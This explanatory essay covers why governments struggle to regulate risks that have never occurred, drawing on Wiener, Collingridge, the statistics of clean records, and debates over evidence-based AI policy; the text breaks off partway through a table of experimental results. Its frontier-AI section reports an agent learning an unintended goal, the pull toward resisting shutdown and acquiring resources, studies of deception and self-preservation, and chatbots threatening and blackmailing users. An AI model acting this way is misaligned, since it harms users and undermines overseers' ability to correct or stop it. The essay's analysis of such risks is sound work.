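# Why policymakers find it hard to act on risks that have never occurred, and how such risks are communicated

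## What makes a risk unprecedented

Governments usually write safety law after accidents. A ferry sinks or a drug injures patients, investigators work out why, and officials change the rules to make a repeat less likely. The change comes too late for the first victims, but it helps protect others. Governments may not be able to learn this way about some technological dangers. If the harm has never occurred, investigators have no accident to examine, and in the worst cases the first occurrence could be so destructive that nobody would be able to apply the lessons from it.

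Some people who work on unprecedented risks doubt that governments can act on them without a disaster first. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people involved in governing artificial intelligence (AI) or biotechnology, including civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several described governance as reactive. In late 2019, a senior government adviser recalled that the United States rethought homeland security only after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and expected the same to happen with pandemic preparedness: "Something's going to happen, and then it's going to be obvious". Within months, Covid-19 was spreading around the world. The sample was small and recruited largely through personal contacts, so it cannot represent policymakers in general, but Recchia and Belfield,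 two risk researchers at Cambridge, make the same diagnosis. They point out that governments developed around older threats such as invasion and terrorism, and that nobody has yet had "a sharp lesson" from unprecedented risks.

People often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, but the difference matters here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A dangerous virus in a laboratory freezer is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how likely the virus is to escape and how many people it would then make ill.

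An unprecedented risk is a possible harm of a kind or size that has not occurred in recorded history. The definition includes size because a familiar kind of event can still be larger than any on record. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, so pandemics have precedents, but a pandemic that killed most of humanity would have none. Analysts can estimate the risk of dying in a car by dividing deaths by miles driven. An unprecedented harm has no past cases to count, so they have to estimate its probability from theory, experiments on parts of the problem, or expert judgement.

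### Rare, uncertain and unknown risks

People often use "unprecedented" loosely for risks that are merely rare, uncertain or unknown. Two examples in the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's review of *Catastrophe*, a book by the American judge Richard Posner, help distinguish these terms (Wiener 2005, *Book Reviews*). Wiener noted that scientists can study past asteroid collisions for evidence of how often they happen. A collision large enough to cause mass extinction is therefore rare, but it has precedents, even if no human saw them. Posner also considered a hypothetical particle accelerator accident that would create a "strangelet", a cluster of quarks that converts the Earth into a small dense lump. This has never happened, so the case for or against worrying about it rests entirely on physics.

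A risk can have precedents and still be too uncertain for its probability to be estimated. The climate has changed abruptly before, yet Posner declined to estimate the expected loss from abrupt climate change because he could not assign a probability to such a change.

An unknown risk is one that nobody has yet thought of. Manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators around 1930, but chemists did not propose that these gases could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, so governments had no warning for more than forty years. The strangelet accident, by contrast, has never occurred, but people can describe it in some detail. Most disputes over unprecedented risks concern dangers of this second kind, and are about whether the description is right.

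Precedent also comes in degrees. The engineering textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* uses the term "experimental technology" for new technology with so little operational experience that its benefits and risks are uncertain or unknown. Bridges normally don't count as experimental because engineers have built so many, but a bridge made of a new material or put to a new use can.

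### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener based a general argument on the lack of experience in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture gets all the profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass. Every herder has the same incentive to add animals, and together they ruin the pasture.

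Societies, however, solve many problems of this type. Overuse is visible while it is happening, and people suffer some of the harm, learn from it, and organise. In his earlier review, Wiener listed what helps: rising prices and other signs of scarcity, reciprocity among users, monitoring, and sanctions for those who take too much. He cited the US Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, as evidence that collective action can work even on a national or global scale.

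A rare catastrophe gives them no such education. Nothing grows gradually scarcer beforehand, and the event may leave little or no chance to respond. Wiener calls the resulting neglect the tragedy of the uncommons, and he names three causes:

- The unavailability heuristic: people judge how likely something is by the examples that come to mind, and here none does.
- Mass numbing: sympathy goes most readily to a single identified victim and fails to keep pace as the number of victims grows.
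- Underdeterrence: the threat of lawsuits or punishment does little to restrain risk-takers if the disaster would also sweep away the courts, or the culprits.

Wiener expects experts to be more concerned than the public about uncommons risks, whereas in disputes over risks that people have experienced, the public is often more worried than the experts.

Wiener's main normative claim is that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason than uncertainty for precaution against rare catastrophes. Precaution means acting to limit a possible harm before there is proof that it will occur, and arguments over it usually concern how sure a government must be before it restricts something. With an ordinary risk, people can learn from mistakes. Airbags, for example, saved adults but killed some children, and the remedy was to put children in the back seat and build airbags that adjust to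 the occupant. Because engineers could correct the errors as they appeared, without foreseeing them all, this kind of uncertainty is a reason to watch closely and revise.

In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) recommends learning from experience in much of regulation, through periodic reviews, safety boards that study crises, and licences that let a new drug or vehicle reach more people as experience accumulates. He makes an exception for existential risks, which might end all life or civilisation, because such events are too rare to learn from, too large to stir sympathy, and too destructive to wait for before acting.

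The exception does not cover every unprecedented risk. People can survive a new kind of harm and learn from it, and Wiener himself would handle regional and local catastrophes with a mixture of prevention and learning. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how bad the first occurrence could be, which is often the point in dispute. Someone who expects a new technology to fail first in small, correctable ways will treat it as an airbag problem, while someone who thinks the first failure could be catastrophic will treat it as an uncommons problem.

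Even where the argument applies, it does not settle how much to spend. The standard method is to multiply the probability of a loss by its size. Posner assumed that extinction would cost 12 billion lives, half of them in future generations, and valued each at a deliberately low $50,000, for a total loss of $600 trillion. On these figures, removing a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction would be worth $600 million a year. But the probability of an unprecedented harm is a guess, and small changes in that guess change the answer by enormous sums. Wiener added that the lower the probability one is willing to consider, the more catastrophes one can imagine, and that if extinction counts as an infinite loss, every one of them deserves unlimited effort. He thought this would make it nearly impossible to set priorities.

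Precautions can also cause catastrophes. An attempt to deflect an asteroid, for example, might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. Wiener has made this point since the 1990s, calling such problems risk-risk trade-offs. He wants governments to compare the danger they are preventing with the dangers they create, rather than simply stop whatever might be disastrous.

### The Collingridge dilemma

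Waiting for better evidence would be a sensible response to much of this if it didn't usually make technologies harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling (2018) in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that a technology can be controlled in its early stages, but too little is known then about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow.

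CFCs went through both stages. In 1930 a manufacturer could have chosen another refrigerant at modest cost, but had no reason to. By the time chemists found a reason, factories, refrigerators and spray cans worldwide depended on the gases. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that other technologies, investments and habits grow up around a technology until changing it means changing them too.

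Collingridge wanted decisions that people could reverse cheaply if they turned out to be wrong, rather than greater efforts by governments to predict. He called this quality corrigibility. It meant keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error, limiting entrenchment, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but seldom take up his proposals for dealing with it.

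Much of Collingridge's advice also applies to unprecedented catastrophes, but it assumes that people will eventually discover their mistakes and be able to correct them. In Wiener's worst cases, people discover the mistake only when the catastrophe happens, which is too late to correct it. Keeping options open is still worthwhile in these cases, provided that governments use those options before the harm occurs.

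### Frontier AI and loss of control

Advanced AI is the main current example of an unprecedented risk. General-purpose AI can perform many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions, and frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models on large amounts of data, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and then refine them by rewarding some outputs over others. They cannot fully predict or fully control the results. Many models now also work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company's computer systems.

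Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues focus on the severe version, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, they say, the system must be able to undermine human control and tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

Newcomers find the tendency strangest, since nobody would build it in on purpose, but training can produce an unwanted goal by accident. In one example, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that matched the training data but differed from what its makers wanted. This was harmless in a game, but a similar mismatch in a far more capable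 system is a worry, because acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown and resisting interference would help with almost any goal such a system might have.

Experts disagree sharply about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experiments have not settled the disagreement. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The systems studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier, a generation behind the most advanced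 systems when the assessment appeared. Newer tests will help, but Uuk and colleagues suspect there is a limit to what tests can show, because a fully realistic experiment on the most dangerous properties may be too dangerous to run responsibly.

Whether loss of control counts as unprecedented depends on how one defines it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared the definitions in use and found no agreed one. A bill before the US Senate, for instance, would include a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended, whereas several expert statements require no clear path back to control. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is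 permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

Deviation, in which an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended, has many precedents. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot threatened to blackmail and hack a user. Strict loss of control has never occurred. People who use the same phrase for both can talk past each other at length, with one side pointing to incidents and the other to the absence of any catastrophe. It is hard to say how far the small cases are evidence about the large one, and the question comes up whenever someone describes an accident as a warning shot.

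Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Rules made too early may be ineffective and hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive data may mean acting only after serious harm. Officials have faced versions of this problem with nuclear power, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer, asteroids and the year 2000 computer bug, and they sometimes acted before a disaster occurred. That history bears on what stops governments from acting on a danger that has never materialised, and what has been shown to help them act.

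## What a record without disasters shows, and the case for waiting

The reassurance a clean record offers depends on how many trials it contains and how similar those trials were. Officials warned about an unprecedented risk can answer that the technology has been in use for years and nothing terrible has happened. That is a good answer for lifts, where a few years without a disaster include billions of trips, but a much weaker one for nuclear weapons or frontier AI.

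### How much a clean record rules out

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, about 80 years ago. Suppose, for simplicity, that each year has the same chance p of a nuclear war, independent of other years. The chance of n years without a war is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 10%, the chance of 80 years without a war would be about 1 in 4,600, so p was almost certainly below 10%.

Statisticians usually treat a value of p as implausible if it would give a clean record of this length less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. For 80 years, the bound is about 3.7% a year.

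A 3.7% chance of nuclear war each year adds up to about an 85% chance of at least one in the next 50 years, so someone who accepts the 80-year record as evidence could still expect a nuclear war within a lifetime. They could also put the chance at one in a million a year. The record is good evidence against high annual probabilities, but it does little to distinguish between low ones.

People who want a single estimate rather than a bound often use a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It first treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the record. After n trials without a disaster, the estimated chance of one in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). For 80 years that is 1/82, or about 1.2%, and the same method gives a 38% chance of at least one war over the next 50 years. The rule's weak point is its starting assumption, which puts the chance of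 disaster at one half before any trials. That is absurd for most technologies, and the assumption still strongly affects the estimate when the record is short.

Analysts therefore look for other evidence. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites combined estimates from experts and forecasters that put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. That is a third of Laplace's figure and a tenth of the upper bound, and 80 years without such a war are compatible with all three.

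Shorter records are even weaker evidence of safety. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that this success contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes give an upper bound of 28% on the chance of failure per launch, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 9%, both far higher than airline passengers would accept. To bring the upper bound down to one in a thousand per year, a government would have to wait about 3,000 years without a disaster.

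### When the trials keep changing

The formulas also assume that every trial is alike. Challenger's last launch was in colder weather than any earlier shuttle launch, and the cold stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The earlier launches were therefore poor evidence that this one would be safe.

With AI, nearly every trial differs from the one before, because developers release new models several times a year and customers connect them to more tools and give them longer tasks. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, people can lose control of an AI system only if the system is able to undermine that control. If earlier models lacked that ability, they would have left a clean record however dangerous later models turned out to be. The relevant trials are then the years in which people have used systems that could have caused the disaster, and there may be one such year or none.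 With n = 1, the upper bound is 95% and Laplace's estimate is one in three. Both figures are this high because there is almost no data to put into the formulas, so they are not a reason to panic.

Change can also make a technology safer, as engineers fix faults and operators gain skill. People who judge it by an old accident may then overestimate the present danger, the opposite of the mistake they may make with an old clean record.

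Extinction creates another difficulty, because nobody would be alive to record it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a case from particle physics. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, they considered whether its collisions could destroy the Earth, for instance by creating strangelets. One reassuring argument was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often at much higher energies, and these bodies are still here. This looks like a clean record over an enormous number of trials.

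In 2005, however, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If such collisions destroyed most planets, any people left would live on the planets that survived, and they would have the same clean record. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using a model of how planets form, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion a year. The collider appears to have been safe, but by then it had been running for five years on a safety argument that didn't account for this effect.

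### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues use cases like this to make a general point about very small probabilities. Suppose an expert report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The figure assumes that the report's reasoning is sound. Write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". What the report provides is P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. What a government needs is P(X), and the two are related by a standard formula:

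P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the experts are wrong. Ord and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The second half then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe happened, by far the most likely explanation would be that the experts had made a mistake.

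One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The error can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using an incomplete theory, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a simple calculation error, in which one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

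The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. One analysis of the strangelet danger put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times larger than the estimated risk.

Allowing for error nearly always raises a risk estimate that is already close to zero. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate near zero has almost no room to fall. For a 10% estimate, the same adjustment makes little difference and may go in either direction.

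This limits the argument's use in disputes about AI. It is a good reply to someone who claims to have proved that loss of control is impossible, since the proof may be wrong, but it doesn't support someone who puts the risk at 10%, whose reasoning may be wrong too. It helps to have several independent arguments for the same conclusion. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful machine near Geneva, was better in this respect, because a mistake in one of its three arguments would not invalidate the others. The first was that any black holes would evaporate, the second that stable ones would probably carry an electric charge, and the third that, if both points were wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars.

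### Losses with no clear upper limit

The size of a loss can be as uncertain as its probability, and in a 2009 paper on climate change the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. In some distributions, such as that of adult height, extreme values become rare so quickly that they hardly affect the average. In a "fat-tailed" distribution, they become rare slowly enough that they can dominate it. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 billion, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion, and so on. Each step adds $100 million to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit and any estimate of it depends on where the analyst stops counting.

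Weitzman connected fat tails to a lack of experience. Analysts with few observations don't know how widely outcomes can vary, and once they allow for this, extreme outcomes become much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. He also assumed, as economists often do, that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are, without limit as they approach having nothing. Under these two assumptions, the value of protecting a little future consumption becomes infinite. Weitzman concluded that analysts must cap the worst possible loss to get an answer at all, and that their answer may depend mainly on the cap, which they have hardly any data to choose. He did not think society should spend everything it has on the climate.

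William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under narrow conditions. If the pain of losing consumption had no limit, people would give up nearly everything they own to remove any chance, however small, of ending up with nothing, and they don't. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would happen only if governments did nothing as the evidence mounted. This second argument is persuasive for a harm that builds up over decades, but less so for a sudden one, which might leave governments no time to act.

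Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from the assumptions and that we can learn little about the world from it. But Weitzman's practical warning still holds. Anyone shown an expected loss for an unprecedented catastrophe should ask what worst case the analyst assumed. The same applies to the loss estimates that agencies and insurers derive from scenarios.

### The case for waiting

The arithmetic so far has mostly been an argument against complacency, but it is just as much a problem for high estimates of unprecedented risks. The best case for waiting starts from that problem. Its serious defenders think governments should hold off on costly restrictions, especially limits on AI development, until there is better evidence that they are needed, though not ignore AI in the meantime.

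Two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make this argument most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability of human extinction from AI to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the probability of a disaster is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass casualties, but nobody can tell from these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to reason from a reliable theory. That works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. The future of AI depends on technical progress and governance, and there is no comparable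 theory of either. The last way is to trust the forecaster's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor say the resulting numbers are only guesses.

The guesses also differ widely. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. The participants had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

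Track records cannot settle which of them to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better.

They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that an unexplained guess is not one. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants the restriction. For example, someone who loses a business because the state banned the free release of AI models is entitled to ask where the 10% estimate came from.

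Bad rules also cause harm. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions resistance to self-driving cars, which it describes as safer than human drivers. If this is right, each delay leads to avoidable deaths, though nobody can identify the victims. Early rules can also target the wrong thing. Several proposals would apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but that threshold becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as developers learn to get the same performance with less computing power.

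Kapoor and colleagues instead want society to become more resilient, meaning better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to be widely available whatever governments do. But they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, and that resilience is the most neglected defence. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens, for example, would help against any pandemic, whether it came from a wild animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist with an AI system.

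The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that restricting access to dangerous models is brittle, because the policy fails if even one developer leaks a model. Resilience spreads defences across society, so a single failure matters less.

This is a strong argument against letting a single number drive policy, but a weaker one for waiting. Resilience takes money and effort now, and the Knight Institute essay warns that governments that neglect it may be forced into harsher, less effective measures. Resilience also assumes that something will be left to recover, so it doesn't answer the main worry of anyone who thinks the first serious failure of AI could be permanent.

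### The case against waiting for observed harm

Choosing not to regulate is also a decision under uncertainty. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point using the Challenger engineers who warned against launching. They too had no large statistical trials, only expert judgement about a particular weakness. When people have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options, they have only rough and disputed probabilities to go on. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related objection: if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer has to rest on the burden of proof, which is a principle about freedom rather than a finding about AI.

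In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill, although it later informed SB 53, the transparency law that California passed in 2025. The group argued that policymakers should consider evidence from historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make a system misbehave, as well as from harms that have already occurred. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

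The nuclear example is stronger than the case it is meant to support, because physicists could use a well-tested theory to predict what a nuclear weapon would do. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI lacks such a theory. ExxonMobil's researchers, one of the report's historical cases, also had solid physics to work from when they projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

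The report's history of the internet is a closer parallel because nobody could have calculated the risk. The early network's designers built it for a small group of users who trusted each other. Researchers were already writing about its security problems in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network but lost control of it, and it disabled or slowed between 5% and 10% of them within a day. By the time the internet had become a commercial system, its insecure foundations were very hard to replace. Bommasani and colleagues argue that security would have been cheaper to build in early and that a reasonable suspicion was enough to justify trying, though they don't claim that regulators in the 1970s could have foreseen all this.

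Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell go further and argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Much of it belongs to companies that have reasons not to publish it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily test whether a model will state a prejudice openly, but subtler bias in how it describes different groups is harder to detect. If governments act only on existing evidence, they will tend to neglect harms that are unmeasured or kept secret, and especially those that are unprecedented.

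Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the industry, called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". This history is a good reason to ask who is demanding more evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is mistaken. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who makes it as an industry ally.

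Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, for instance by banning a type of model. Process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by making them assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI safety institute.

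The paperwork that process rules require burdens small companies more than large ones, and information collected for one purpose can later become the basis for stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that if better information leads a democracy to choose stricter rules, that is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This seems right, provided that somebody checks whether regulators are learning anything from the documents.

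Shulman and Thornley ask how much a government should spend if it accepts the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war over a century, and get a chance of about 1.85% per decade. They estimate that a set of precautions for the United States would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume these would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point.

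The rest of the calculation follows the method that American agencies use for road safety. If each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, the precautions save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year, because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. The calculation leaves out future generations, so it avoids the infinities that arise in Weitzman's.

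The result depends on the assumed reduction of 1 in 1,000. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure as modest, and it is if Ord's estimates are roughly right, because it would be only about a twentieth of the risk. If the true risk were ten times lower, the precautions would have to remove a third of it to break even. A record without disasters could not show which level of risk is closer to the truth.

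However, most of the money in their plan does not depend on estimates of this kind. More than nine-tenths of the itemised spending goes on protection against pandemics, including vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring for new pathogens. Shulman and Thornley show separately that these measures would be worth buying to prevent another pandemic like Covid-19, which has plenty of precedents. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. On their cautious figures, that spending would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Even someone who distrusts every published estimate might consider research worth funding on those terms. The calculation does not justify stopping AI development, which would cost far more.

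The two sides therefore agree on more than the phrase "evidence-based policy" suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and many process rules and resilience measures fit that description. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and a co-author of the 2026 essay on resilience. The two sides still disagree about expensive restrictions that are worth having only if the risk is high.

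### How recent AI forecasts turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that forecasts of AI risk were biased upward, partly because people who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to go into the field. They thought that if any forecasters should be believed, it was the superforecasters, who gave lower estimates than the AI experts.

Two years later, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions about AI progress, including his own, with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much.

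Some forecasts were far off. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

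These forecasts were about what AI can do, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction in the same way. A system can be very good at mathematics without being dangerous. Todd also found that most forecasters had been right to expect little effect on economic output or employment so far, which fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues that institutions slow down the effects of new technology. His review still weakens the case for waiting in two ways. It gives less reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, since those estimates depended partly on how capable they expected AI to become. It also means that a record without disasters goes out of date sooner than most people assumed, so a government that plans to wait until AI systems are visibly more capable may have less time than its advisers told it.

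### What a clean record justifies

A clean record is good evidence for doing more of the same thing. If 100 hospitals have used an AI system for a year without a serious accident, the upper bound on the risk of one is about 3% per hospital per year, and a regulator has some reason to let similar hospitals use the same system for the same task. The regulator would have much less reason to approve a new model that can also prescribe drugs, because none of the 100 hospitals tested that danger. A year of use at 100 hospitals is also far too little to show that the risk of a catastrophe is acceptable if even a one-in-a-thousand chance would be intolerable.

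The lack of a long record is not evidence of danger, though. Nobody can rule out disaster from most new technologies in their first years, and a government that banned them all for that reason would give up the benefits of many that are safe. When there is no useful record, the case for a burdensome restriction has to rest on a specific account of how the disaster would happen, and on how well each step of that account holds up when tested.

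## How people judge dangers they have not experienced

A regulator can check an account of a possible disaster step by step, but most people, including most ministers, start with a feeling about how likely it is. That feeling depends on what they have seen and what others have told them. Nobody has seen an unprecedented disaster, so people must rely on other people's accounts. Psychologists have found that people treat what they have seen very differently from what they have been told.

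### Availability and unavailability

Wiener's unavailability heuristic is the reverse of the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut that makes something seem more likely the more easily people can think of examples of it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates this shortcut with a well-known puzzle about whether a random English word is more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people choose the first answer because words that start with R are easier to recall, but R is more common as the third letter. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named the heuristic in 1973, asked 152 people about five letters that all appear more often in third place than first, and 105 participants thought that most of the five were more common in first place.

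Judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common events leave more memories than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency, such as heavy news coverage, makes an event memorable, and when they have no examples to remember. Andrew Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* quotes the journalist Bryan Walsh's example of asteroids: nobody has seen one on a collision course with the Earth, so people treat the threat as unreal regardless of the statistics. Almost 70 years after nuclear weapons were last used in war, a writer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* similarly remarked that to nonspecialists these weapons "seem very good at not exploding".

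Memories of real disasters also fade. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, cite a study of 1,300 settlements hit by major floods. By the second generation, people were moving from safer sites back towards the river. Hertwig and Wulff also report that most South Koreans became indifferent to North Korea's missile tests, of which there were 147 between 1984 and March 2020. But South Koreans responded to Covid-19 faster than most of the world, after a badly handled outbreak of MERS, a related disease, had caused panic in 2015.

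### Reading the odds and learning from experience

A doctor and a parent can disagree about a vaccine even if they have read the same statistics. At the low end of published estimates, 2 in 10,000 children have a fever-related seizure after the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The parent reads that figure and pictures a child having a seizure. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that a doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one such seizure, and many doctors therefore never see one.

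Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested this difference with gambles in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave each of 100 students at the Technion in Haifa three of six problems, each with two options. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their odds on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, one for each option, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that option. These students could press as often as they liked, for free, before choosing which option to play for real money, at two cents a point.

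One problem offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points on average, so the sure loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with only 28% of those who sampled. The table gives the results for all six problems, with the option that is better on average in the first column.

| Better option on average | Other option | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose the better option after sampling |
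|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | Sure gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
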